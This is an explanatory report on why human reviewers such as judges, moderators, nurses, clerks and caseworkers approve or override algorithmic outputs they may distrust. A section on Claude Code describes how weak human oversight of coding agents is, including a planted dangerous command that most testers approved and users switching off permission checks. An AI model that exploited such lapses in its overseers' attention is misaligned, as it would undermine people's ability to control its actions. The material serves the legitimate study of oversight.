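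### A recommendation without a new prediction

A change in Kentucky law allowed Albright to test whether a recommendation affects judges even when it adds no information about risk. Court staff there interviewed each person after an arrest, calculated a score and telephoned a judge, who set bail within minutes. The judge could hear whether the person's risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law introduced a recommendation of release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. There was no recommendation for people at high risk, and the method of calculating the score stayed the same.

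The recommendation was much more lenient than the judges had been. About 90% of defendants were at low or moderate risk, but only about a third of all defendants had been released without money bail. Judges could still require money bail by giving a short reason, such as "flight risk", over the phone.

Albright examined about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. After the law took effect, release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%, for people at low or moderate risk. It did not rise similarly for people at high risk, so a general turn towards leniency probably does not explain the increase.

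A second comparison used people close to the boundary between moderate and high risk. High risk began at 14 on a scale of 0 to 24. After the law changed, people just below the boundary were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than people just above it. But the gap was already 6.5 percentage points before the law changed, because judges responded to the word "high" and people above the boundary were more likely to have past felony convictions. Subtracting the old gap leaves about 6.2 percentage points as the effect of the recommendation.

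The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had previously been optional, so part of the change may have come from some judges hearing it for the first time. To estimate how often judges had already been using risk levels, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changed but the recommendation didn't. The size of the jump there before and after the law suggested that they had used them in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, Albright estimated the effect of the recommendation at between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. Only 16% of people just above the boundary avoided money bail, so this was a relative increase of 30% to 40%.

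That range allows for uncertainty about how many judges used the risk levels, but not for sampling error, which may be considerable because the data cover less than three months before the law. A simpler check by Albright supports the result. Among people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors, and who any judge could see were low risk, the rate of release without money bail also rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

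Albright's explanation is that recommendations change who gets the blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, she can point to the state's advice if it recommended release. She is more exposed if she went against advice to detain, as in McLaughlin and Spiess's model. Albright notes that a Milwaukee prosecutor faced calls for his removal after a man out on low bail killed people, partly because the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment.

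The Kentucky data fit this explanation but can't confirm it, because Albright observed judges' decisions and not their fears. Judges may have felt obliged to respect the legislature's wishes. Some may have followed the recommendation because it had become the default and departing from it meant giving a reason, if only a short one. According to a summary of the study on the website of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, where Albright works, recommendations may change "the cost of certain decisions", a broader claim that would cover all of these possibilities.

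Whatever the cause, the judges changed their decisions even though the score had not become more accurate. Someone who saw only that judges were using money bail less might have concluded that they had come to trust the algorithm.

Albright suggests that fear of blame may also explain why judges in the mid-Atlantic city became stricter after an unrelated arrest for a violent crime. Angelova and colleagues regard this as an overreaction to vivid news. But if such an arrest made the public watch lenient judges more closely, releasing anyone would have become riskier for their careers. They might then have jailed more people without changing their opinion of the defendants or the score.

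## How do content moderators treat AI labels they do not trust?

Content moderators often have less than 20 seconds for each post, compared with the few minutes a judge may have for each defendant. Social media companies first run posts through software that looks for breaches of their rules and removes some posts automatically. Paid moderators, many employed by outsourcing firms, review much of what remains, along with posts that users report and appeals to restore removed posts. A moderator may see an AI label naming the rule a post seems to break, or a highlight over suspicious words or objects. The moderator then leaves the post up, removes it or limits its reach.

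The University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025) reports that moderators in India routinely received about 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, or one every 19 seconds if they took no breaks. Their employers expected at least 95% accuracy. Blackwell's *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) points out that moderators also have to memorise complex policies that often change.

An accuracy target of 95% discourages moderators from rubber-stamping AI labels only if fewer than 95% of the labels are right. If 97% are right, a moderator can meet the target by approving them all. If only 70% are right, approving them all will miss the target, unless the people who check her work rely on the same labels.

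### Moderators see the AI's hardest cases

TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them through automated detection (Elton, 2026, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*). Moderators deal largely with what the software misses or can't settle. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) describes a system that keeps the software's label when its score is very high or very low and has people label the videos in between. Those labels are used to train other models, not to remove videos directly, but platforms often divide enforcement in a similar way. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Liao and colleagues, 2022) proposes letting people write the rules for where a model decides alone.

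This division affects how good the AI looks to a moderator. Suppose it labels 1,000 posts. It decides 900 by itself and gets 1% of them wrong, then sends her the other 100 with labels that are wrong 40% of the time. The AI labels about 95% of all the posts correctly, but only 60% of the ones she reviews. Her manager could truthfully call the system accurate overall, but her lower opinion of it is a better guide to the posts in her queue.

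The model in *Towards Autopilot Labeling* performed better in some languages than others, and its errors in the weakest language group tended to be harmless videos that it flagged. Moderators who work in different languages could therefore have good reason to trust the same tool to different degrees.

### "We don't even look at them"

In August 2025, Bloomberg reported that 12 of 13 professional moderators interviewed said their AI tools made the job harder (the story also ran in The Star as *AI is replacing online moderators, but it's bad at the job*). Zhanerke Kadenova, who works for a moderation firm in Kazakhstan, said the AI's suggestions did not match about 80% of the time, and that she and her colleagues "don't even look at them". A moderator of African TikTok videos, whom Bloomberg called Kevin, put the failure rate at up to 70%.

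These are workers' estimates, and nobody checked them against a sample of posts. They probably don't describe yes/no labels, because a moderator could be right 80% of the time by reversing one that was wrong 80% of the time. Kevin's examples concern details, such as a video in which the AI pointed to a car's fuel gauge instead of the speedometer, which read 200 kilometres per hour. Such a label could still be right that the video shows dangerous driving.

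Kadenova has given up on the AI's suggestions, but she does not automatically override them all. Unlike a doctor who dismisses an alert, a moderator who ignores a label still has to decide what to do with the post. If she reviews the post properly, her decisions can be as informative as they would be without the AI, and they will replace many of its wrong labels. However, she loses any help the AI could have given with violations she would miss.

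Kevin distrusted the AI as well, but he corrected its errors and added detailed labels of his own, which left him less time for urgent problems. He believed that his corrections were training a system that would replace him, though his bosses hadn't told him so. He noticed that several colleagues had to review the same video and answer detailed questions about it, such as whether a hand came down at a particular speed.

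The companies gave a more favourable account. TikTok told Bloomberg that its use of AI to support moderators was "still in very early stages" and that new tools had to meet firm quality benchmarks. It also said moderators now concentrate on rarer cases that depend heavily on context, which fits the idea that the cases they see are unusually difficult. Meta said mistakes were a small portion of the content it removed. Roblox has said it uses AI only where AI performs significantly better than people at scale. X did not respond.

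The tools have also changed since 2025. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that, according to Meta, its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. Meta employees told the *Guardian* that the AI still struggled with nuance, particularly outside English. Both accounts could be true, because an average over all posts can hide poor performance on difficult posts or in some languages.

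### Training a replacement

Moderators have good reason to fear for their jobs. In August 2025, TikTok announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London. By June 2026, AI was doing half of Meta's content review, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Meta wanted to raise the share above 90% for certain formats by the end of the year. Outsourcing firms in different countries also compete for the same contracts, which makes the jobs easy to move (The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2025).

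This fear gives moderators a reason to resent even an accurate AI. A moderator who expects her corrections to train her replacement might stop making them, and approving wrong labels would also save her time. None of the moderators whom Bloomberg quoted described doing this, although people who had stopped trying would have little reason to tell a journalist. Peter, another Nigerian moderator, sees the work as a community service. He reported slurs that the AI had missed, then watched his company's system begin to recognise some of them. He and Kevin seem to have felt the kind of duty that can keep a distrustful reviewer's decisions informative.

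### When following the label is quicker

A moderator who distrusts an AI may still follow its suggestions because she has no time to do anything else. For *To let content be or not be* (2025), Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas interviewed 16 moderators in India about how they make decisions. They describe one of these moderators in *Hard labour conditions of online moderators directly affect how well the internet is policed* (2025). Her supervisor had told her to make sure no word highlighted in yellow remained on a profile. The researchers watched over a screen-share as she removed the highlighted words without considering their context.

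Her rubber-stamping is weak evidence about whether she trusted the software, because her employer had in effect ordered her to follow its suggestions. The tools also often showed posts without the surrounding conversation, so a moderator might have had no way to check whether a word was a joke.

Even small differences in effort affected decisions. Removing a post or ending a live stream took two steps, while limiting a post's reach took four. To save time, one moderator skipped posts flagged for limited reach, leaving them untouched until a colleague dealt with them. According to the University of Queensland, moderators on some platforms were more likely to remove such posts altogether, a harsher penalty than the flag called for.

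With 1,500 items to review, a moderator who spent five extra seconds on one item in ten would lose 12.5 minutes, enough time to review about 39 other items. In the decision model described earlier, quotas discourage moderators from checking labels, and detailed corrections like Kevin's discourage them from overriding labels. A moderator facing both pressures could approve most labels even if she thought many were wrong.

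A moderator may also lose money or her job if she falls behind. Freelance moderators in one work group got a message that they could leave if they couldn't complete their targets. UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens* draws on a survey of 206 moderators and interviews with more than 40 workers in six countries. It found cases where half of a moderator's pay depended on bonuses for speed and output. A moderator in Colombia said that "they punish us for not meeting the quality standard, which changes every month". Some workers who misjudged a disturbing video had to rewatch it until they gave the correct answer.

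It isn't clear that these penalties make moderators follow the AI. A penalty for mistakes could make moderators check more carefully if an independent expert decides what counts as a mistake. But if the person judging their decisions starts from the AI's label, disagreeing with that label is riskier than accepting it. UNI doesn't explain how employers decide which answers are correct. The union also campaigns on moderators' behalf, and its interviews are better evidence that such penalties exist than of how common they are.

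### How often do moderators approve wrong labels?

There is much less evidence about moderators than about clinicians and judges. There appears to be no published figure for how often professional moderators approve wrong AI labels in their daily work. Claims that they approve labels without really reviewing them usually rest on interviews, or on the assumption that nobody could judge properly at the speed moderators work. Platforms don't publish data on individual moderators' performance, so outsiders can rarely check these claims.

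*Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves et al., 2024) comes closest to testing how moderators treat AI labels they do not trust. The researchers asked 25 experienced Snapchat moderators to judge 2,400 text posts each, 800 in each of three conditions. The moderators saw only the post in the first condition, and in the second they also saw a generic explanation of the rule it supposedly broke. In the third, they saw a structured explanation, which highlighted parts of the post and showed how they broke the rule, for example by marking one phrase as the target and another as a dehumanising comparison. The researchers took the explanations from an existing dataset and edited them to imitate an AI that sometimes made mistakes.

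| | Generic explanation | Structured explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on time per post | No detectable effect | 1.34 seconds faster (7.4%) |
| Moderators who used it consistently | 8% | 60% |
| Moderators who used it only when in doubt | 80% | 32% |
| Moderators who ignored it | 12% | 8% |

The last three rows come from a survey after the experiment, in which 84% of the moderators said they preferred the structured explanations. With only 25 people, the difference between 12% and 8% is one moderator. The difference in consistent use is larger, and it suggests that the same moderators will pay more attention to an AI's output if it points to something they can check in the post.

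In each condition, 10% of the posts were harmless, but both kinds of explanation presented them as violations. Another 10% broke the rules but came with wrong explanations. The moderators' accuracy on these posts did not differ significantly from their accuracy without explanations, so the wrong labels did not noticeably mislead them.

This result is encouraging, but it may not apply to a normal shift. The researchers told the moderators to judge the post and not the explanation, whereas the supervisor in India told a moderator to remove every highlighted word. The moderators knew the researchers were timing them, but they averaged 18 seconds per post, close to the pace in India. Speed alone may therefore not explain mechanical approval. The study didn't measure distrust and could have missed small effects.

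It also shows why a single accuracy score is a poor test of oversight. Without explanations, individual moderators' accuracy ranged from 73% to 92%. Someone who called every post a violation would have scored 90%, because only 10% of the posts were harmless. The moderator who scored 73% must have passed at least 17% of all the posts as harmless where the dataset's answer was "violation". She may have judged posts less accurately than someone who flagged everything, or she may have disagreed with the crowdworkers who supplied the dataset's answers.

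Wrong explanations seem to have more influence on crowdworkers, who do short online tasks for small payments. Calabrese and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Wang and colleagues in which wrong explanations risked changing crowdworkers' minds about whether a post was hateful. But *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found little or no automation bias in studies where experts did tasks from their own work. The survey suggests crowdworkers often accept an AI's advice because they want to finish quickly. Moderators know the rules much better, but they have the same reason to hurry when they must meet a quota.

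Attitudes to AI may also matter. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who disliked AI corrected more of its labels and were more accurate overall, though they were checking emissions tables, not social media posts. In *Power Echoes* (2026), Li, Tu and colleagues studied a task closer to moderation, asking 50 recruits to judge disputes between customers and merchants. Some recruits received suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, which reduced most of their biases in favour of the more powerful side. However, the researchers had deliberately written good suggestions, based on real moderators' judgements, so the experiment can't show how people respond to bad ones.

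*Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) reports rare data from a working system, the comment sections of the American news site AOL. The software either published a comment and sent it to a paid moderator to check, or held it for a moderator's approval. Barnoy examined ten uncivil comments, including threats, hate speech and personal attacks. The moderators' final decisions matched the software's first choice on six. They blocked three comments that the software had published and published one that it had held.

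These moderators didn't simply accept whatever the software did. But the 40% figure doesn't estimate the override rate across the whole queue, because the company and the researchers picked the ten comments as typical examples of different kinds of incivility. Holding a comment is also a weaker signal than recommending its removal, since a held comment is left for a moderator to decide.

There was also no agreed right answer about which comments to block. When 863 registered users judged the same comments, most wanted to keep the three that the software had published and the moderators had blocked. Those three overrides therefore count as corrections by the moderators' standard but as mistakes by the users' standard.

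## When do people approve outputs from a system they distrust?

The moderator in India who removed every highlighted word may have doubted the software, but her work record showed only agreement. Approval like hers attracts less attention than a hospital's 90% override rate because nothing appears to be wrong. To establish that someone approved outputs she distrusted, researchers need to know how often she approved them, what she thought of them, and what would have happened to her if she had disagreed. They rarely have evidence on all three for the same people.

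A reviewer may approve outputs from a system she distrusts because she would be penalized for disagreeing, has no time to check, or expects an objection to change nothing. The reason affects what she could tell her employer. A reviewer who fears a penalty may know exactly which outputs are wrong and could report them if it were safe, but one who had no time to check would not know which to report.

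### When disagreeing carries a penalty

Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, received an alert that one of her patients had sepsis. *Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, recounts that she was sure the alert was wrong because the algorithm had not allowed for the patient's leukaemia. Hospital rules told nurses to follow a protocol whenever the system flagged sepsis, and Beebe followed it. She could have overridden the alert only with a doctor's approval, and she could have faced discipline if she was wrong.

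The alert may have been right, but Beebe had a specific, checkable reason to doubt it. A hospital that recorded only her response would never have learned that reason.

Like the model's blame-fearing judge, Beebe risked punishment only for wrongly departing from the system's advice. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes the same fear among operators of automated systems, who may leave an output alone because they worry about the consequences of overriding a system that later proves right. Operators may also feel unqualified to challenge a system that handles complex data. That is closer to deference than to distrust, and it doesn't fit Beebe, who was confident in her own judgement.

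Nurses who object openly to an AI's output can face conflict. Scientific American describes a case in which a protocol turned an AI alert into an order to give a patient fluids. A nurse, Hart, objected because the patient's kidneys were already compromised, and the objection came across as defiance. The argument was escalating when a doctor overheard it and ordered a drug that would raise the patient's blood pressure without adding fluid. Hart did not give in, but a less confident nurse, or one with no doctor nearby, might have.

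Requiring nurses to respond to every alert isn't necessarily bad, as Manzey and colleagues argued for serious hazards that operators can't check, but it matters what nurses are required to do. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, California, estimates that about half the alerts from centralised monitoring systems are false, according to DistilINFO. Hospital policy requires bedside nurses to evaluate every alert, which takes them away from patients who need them more. But the nurses at least still judge the patient's condition, a step that is skipped under a protocol that goes straight from alert to treatment.

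### The Polish job centres

Clerks in Poland's job centres were formally allowed to correct an algorithm but were reluctant to do so. Between 2014 and 2019, the centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could apply for. According to GISWatch, a report series on technology and human rights, staff interviewed each person at a computer, and the software scored each piece of information from 0 to 8 and used the total to choose a profile. Statistics cited by HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute, put 2% of unemployed people in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

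Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska argue in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling shut large numbers of people out of job programmes and deprived them of a right of appeal. Someone with the wrong profile therefore depended heavily on a clerk to correct it.

In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (2022), Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska used interviews, documents and statistics to study why clerks so seldom overruled the algorithm. They point to ambiguous policy, how managers passed that policy on, electronic surveillance and working conditions. Blind faith in the algorithm is a poor explanation, because the clerks were critical of it. Clerks also differed in how they saw their responsibility for the decision. HIIG adds that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category.

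Not all of these pressures involve a penalty. Surveillance might make a clerk afraid to override a profile, but poor working conditions might leave her too busy to question it. A later study of the same tool, *How context matters* (2025), argues that research on oversight had focused on the mental limitations that make people rely too much on automation and neglected the circumstances in which they work. Training in scepticism would have done little for clerks who already distrusted the tool.

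The clerks also found ways to work around the algorithm without openly correcting it. For example, a clerk who conducted the interview could, in principle, have recorded an ambiguous answer in whichever way produced the profile she thought right. The record would then have shown her accepting the computer's profile, even though she had used her own judgement. A low override rate can therefore exaggerate how much staff defer to the tool. It can also make the tool look better than it is, because some of the profiles clerks left unchanged would have been right only because of how they had recorded the answers.

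### Pressure without rubber-stamping

Reviewers under pressure to agree do not always approve everything. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the staff who screen reports of child abuse and neglect see a risk score from 1 to 20 for each family. The score predicts whether the authorities will remove the child from home if the county investigates, and the highest scores lead to a default recommendation to investigate. Allegheny County DHS (2024), the department that runs the service, maintains that screeners always keep their discretion and treat the score as part of a wider assessment.

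Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues studied child welfare workers on the job for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022). The workers described feeling pressure from their organisation to agree with the score, though they had reasons to doubt it. In GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), one worker complained that a prison term from ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today".

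Yet the screeners did depart from the score. GroupLens found that their decisions reduced the racial disparities in its recommendations, and Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova found that screeners were less likely to follow wrong scores. The pressure may have prevented some justified overrides, but it didn't prevent them all.

As with the New York judges, some of the agreement in such records may be coincidence. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they paid attention to extreme scores but disregarded those in the middle of the range. A decision that matched a mid-range score therefore didn't mean the caseworkers had followed it.

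### When objecting seems pointless

A reviewer who faces no penalty for reporting a problem may still keep quiet if she thinks nobody will act on her report. The EDPS gives the example of Ofqual, the exams regulator that used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group with no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. When the Royal Statistical Society offered to help with a review, Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement.

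Ofqual's advisers lacked power, but a reviewer whose employer would gladly correct errors can still keep quiet about them because she wrongly believes that objections are useless. There is little direct evidence of how often this happens.

Some nurses may follow a system they distrust because they can't override it. American Nurse cites a survey in which 61% of 7,200 nurses said they could not trust what AI suggested. In a survey of 2,300 nurses by the largest US nurses' union, 69% of those whose workplaces relied heavily on AI to direct care said the algorithm routinely contradicted their own judgement, and most could not override it. Neither survey measured how often nurses followed wrong advice, and the union has an interest in publicising the problem. But a nurse who can't override a system isn't overseeing it, so her compliance shouldn't be counted as approval.

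Even a reviewer with some influence may decide that objecting isn't worth the trouble. If her employer acts on one report in ten, and each takes her three minutes to write, she spends an average of half an hour per correction. Removing the threat of punishment would not change her mind, though it might persuade a reviewer like Beebe to speak up.

Staff judgement has also prevailed at Beebe's hospital system, UC Davis Health. She helped to pilot the BioButton, a small sensor that tracked oncology patients' heart rate, temperature and breathing, and found its frequent alerts too vague to be useful. The hospital system dropped the device after about a year, having found that nurses detected critical changes faster than its alerts did. Nurses who saw this had some reason to think their observations counted, even if the rules on sepsis alerts gave them reason to doubt it.

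### Approving what an AI agent does

Developers who supervise AI agents can usually block an action with a keystroke. Their main difficulty is the number of requests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally required permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

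We can't tell from either rate whether users trusted Claude, distrusted it but had stopped reading the prompts, or read every command and found nearly all of them harmless. Anthropic thinks most of the prompts were probably for safe, routine commands.

A controlled experiment by Anthropic offers better evidence. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. The table compares the testers' approvals with those of ordinary users.

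| What people were asked to approve | Share approved |
|---|---|
| Permission prompts in ordinary use | 97% |
| Claude's plans in ordinary use | 61% |
| A planted dangerous command (all testers) | 86% |
| A planted dangerous command early in a session | about 83% |
| A planted dangerous command after 50 or more prompts | about 95% |

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Anthropic doesn't report how often they refused harmless ones. If they did so 3% of the time, like users in general, the gap between the two refusal rates would be about 11 percentage points overall, and only 2 points after 50 prompts. By then, their approval would be almost no evidence that a command was safe.

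The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than developers at work. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was promoting auto mode, which replaces most permission prompts with an automated check. It reported that this check blocked 89% of the same commands. But even if developers at work caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still let through more than half.

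Lack of time probably explains some of this. Anthropic estimates that developers have to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day in response to the prompts. At 15 seconds each, 200 prompts would take 50 minutes. But the fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5% looks more like fading attention or a growing habit of approving than a lack of time, unless the testers who reached 50 prompts were less careful to begin with. The experiment is good evidence of rubber-stamping, but it can't show whether the testers distrusted Claude because nobody measured what they thought of it.

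Users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, compared with 3% of its permission prompts. Their general opinion of Claude can't easily explain the difference, since both come from the same system. Plans arrive less often, and a developer can compare a plan with what she wanted. However, some rejections may mean only that she prefers another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure errors caught.

Many users have stopped reviewing individual commands. By June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's command-line users had written rules that approved some commands in advance, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. Anthropic reports that the company Gusto adopted auto mode because "permission fatigue" was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks. Those engineers may have grown tired of the prompts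 without coming to trust the agent more.

### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Anthropic also studied how people's supervision changes as they gain experience, in research republished by The Greek Courier as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it proceed without asking in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with at least 750. But the experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

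Anthropic interprets the gradual rise in automatic approval as "a steady accumulation of trust", but acknowledges that some of it may come from people adjusting the default settings to suit themselves as they learn what Claude can do. The rate could also rise because users tire of the prompts, or because distrustful users quit before reaching 750 sessions.

The interruptions suggest that some users keep supervising after they turn on automatic approval. An experienced user may let routine steps pass and watch for signs of trouble. But someone who approves commands by hand can object by refusing the next prompt, while someone who has switched the prompts off has to interrupt. The higher interruption rate may therefore reflect a different way of objecting rather than greater vigilance. To judge whether the interruptions were informative, we would also need to know whether they happened mainly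 when Claude made mistakes.

### Do developers use tools they distrust?

Surveys seem to provide evidence of distrust, which usage records lack. In the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 46% of developers distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33% trusted it, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). Yet 84% were using the tools or planning to. If the same people answered both questions, at least 30% distrusted the tools' accuracy but were using them or planning to.

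The overlap between heavy use and distrust is less certain. Daily users made up 47.1% of respondents, and 46% of respondents distrusted the tools, so it's possible, though unlikely, that no daily user distrusted them. Frequent use also doesn't show that people approve the output, since a developer might ask an AI for code every day and throw most of it away.

The picture of heavy use alongside low trust has also changed. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 80% of respondents used AI for at least an hour a day, and 62% viewed it favourably. Asked how far they trusted its output at work, 14,304 people answered as follows:

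| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16% |
| Do not trust it for most tasks | 12% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 7% |

Stack Overflow concludes that 87% of developers now have some trust in AI's output, up from 31% a year earlier. Much of that jump may come from the survey question's new wording. A developer who said in 2025 that she distrusted AI's accuracy could, without changing her mind, say in 2026 that she trusted its output when she could easily check it.

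The most popular answer is a sensible attitude for a reviewer, but it amounts to good oversight only if people check the outputs, and they may not have time. Sonar's *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!*, based on answers from more than 1,100 people, reports that faster code generation has not brought the large productivity gains many expected, and identifies verification as a new bottleneck. Sonar sells code-checking software, so it has a reason to emphasise the problem.

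Developers can also act on their doubts by limiting what they use AI for. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% of those who develop with AI use it to generate code in areas they know well, where they can more easily spot mistakes. Only 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) describes a smaller survey in which lack of trust was the most common barrier to learning with AI, cited by 47% of weekly users and 38% of daily users. Only 1% of respondents used AI without consulting anything else. A clerk or nurse whose employer has built the system into her job has much less freedom to keep it out of the decisions she cares about most.

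## Is distrust the cause, or are workload, incentives and poor tools?

Reviewers who distrust a system often have other reasons to review it badly. The doctors who dismissed nearly every drug alert had good reason to doubt the alerts, but they also saw too many and could close each one with a click. The Polish clerks doubted the profiling algorithm and worked under surveillance. Where most alerts are wrong, even a doctor with no general distrust of the software will override most of them. To show that distrust itself is the cause, we would have to compare reviewers who trust a system to different degrees but share the same tool, workload and incentives.

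Some overrides have little to do with accuracy. For *Overriding (In)justice* (2024), Riley interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work across the United States, including the officers who calculate risk scores for judges. She found that officers override the scores for moral, political and professional reasons, sometimes by adjusting the facts they enter. Virginia's tool asks whether a defendant works at least 20 hours a week. One officer counted jobs that defendants hadn't declared for tax, because he thought the question was really about how people spend their time. His choice changes the score but leaves no override on record, and it doesn't show whether he trusts the tool.

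### Sceptics who caught more errors

The best evidence that scepticism can help comes from *Bias in the Loop*, by Beck, Eckman, Kern and Kreuter. They surveyed 3,187 Americans about their attitudes to AI and automation. A week later they invited the same people to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions, a job that seemed unrelated to the survey. Only 1,230 accepted, so the researchers recruited others who hadn't taken the survey, bringing the total to 2,784.

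Each participant saw ten tables, each with a claim to mark as correct or incorrect. One claim, for example, was that a company's 2020 emissions of a certain type were 533 tonnes. The researchers wrote the claims themselves to control which were wrong. They also randomly varied three features of the job. The first three claims were either all correct or all wrong. Some participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a claim, and others did not. Half could win a £0.75 bonus, on top of £1.95 in pay, by finishing among the most accurate 10%. Only the last seven claims counted towards the results, and four of those were wrong.

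| Difference between participants | Randomly assigned? | Result on the last seven claims |
|---|---|---|
| First three claims all wrong, not all right | Yes | No meaningful difference |
| Had to type in the correct figure | Yes | Rejected fewer claims, both wrong and right; 68% accurate, against 66% for the others |
| Could win a bonus | Yes | No meaningful difference |
| More negative attitude to AI | No | Rejected more claims, both wrong and right; more accurate |

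Beck and colleagues emphasise that the extra typing led people to accept more wrong claims. But people also rejected fewer right ones, so their accuracy didn't suffer. The two-point advantage in the table disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. In signal detection terms, the extra work seems to have made people want more evidence before rejecting a claim. That would be harmful in a job where a missed error matters much more than a needless correction.

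In *Bias in the Loop*, people who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors than people who liked it, and they were more accurate even after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. The journal version, published in April 2026, calls attitude the strongest predictor of performance. It plots the differences but gives no figures for them.

Part of the sceptics' advantage may come from the mix of claims. Because four of the seven were wrong, someone who rejected everything would score 57%, and someone who accepted everything would score 43%. Suppose scepticism raised the rejection rate by 10 percentage points for wrong and right claims alike. Accuracy on these seven claims would rise by 1.4 points. With an AI that was wrong only 10% of the time, the same change would lower accuracy by 8 points. The sceptics may have been better at telling right claims from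 wrong ones, or just more willing to reject claims in a task where most were wrong.

The researchers measured attitudes rather than assigning them, so something else about the sceptics could explain their results. For example, people who are wary of AI may also read tables more carefully. The survey also asked about AI and automation in general, which is different from distrusting a particular tool after months of bad experience. The participants were paid volunteers who had chosen a short online job, so even the most hostile had less to resent than a nurse whose hospital makes her follow an AI's alerts.

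The first three claims were the closest the experiment came to randomly assigning distrust, and they made no difference. A run of errors may lower people's opinion of an AI without affecting how they check it. But the researchers didn't ask participants again what they thought of the AI, and anyone who missed the early errors had no reason to think less of it. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants' beliefs may have been too strong for three examples to change, or that participants may have judged each claim on its own.

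Participants' understanding mattered far more than the extra typing or the bonus. They caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules of emissions reporting. On one table, where the claim was right but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the rules, just 21% of answers were correct. A sceptic without that knowledge would have had good reason to hesitate over such claims, but no way to tell whether they were right.

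### A fault in the child welfare scores

A software fault in Allegheny County shows how professionals treated wrong outputs in a real job. After the county began scoring families in August 2016, the fault replaced some of the facts in the calculation with zeros, so many of the scores that staff saw were wrong, though usually only slightly. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared recalculated scores with what staff decided about 11,802 reports of possible abuse or neglect.

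Among families whose displayed score was between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the rest. Staff who followed the displayed score would have treated both groups alike. The extra investigations also seem to have been worthwhile, since social workers offered services to more than half of the under-scored families they investigated, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

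Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. The highest scores triggered a "mandatory" flag, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. They investigated 66% of all flagged cases and 57% of those flagged by mistake. If the flag counts as the system's output, they overrode 43% of the wrong flags and about a third of the right ones. That gap of roughly 10 percentage points means their decisions only weakly distinguished wrong flags from right ones.

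The same researchers reanalysed the data in a second paper (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), this time allowing for the month, the type of allegation and the member of staff. Only 41 reports carried a mistaken flag. Staff seem to have investigated these more often than similar reports without one, although the difference could be due to chance. Needing a supervisor's approval would explain this even if staff had no trust in the flag, as with the caseworker in the decision model.

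The fault didn't occur at random, which makes the findings harder to interpret. Staff may have heard more worrying things on the phone about the families whose scores were too low, so they could have made the right decision without noticing anything odd about the score. But they weren't ignoring the scores. Fogliato and colleagues found that after the tool was introduced, staff investigated 77% of the reports that deserved a flag, up from 65%, and 49% of the others, down from 61%.

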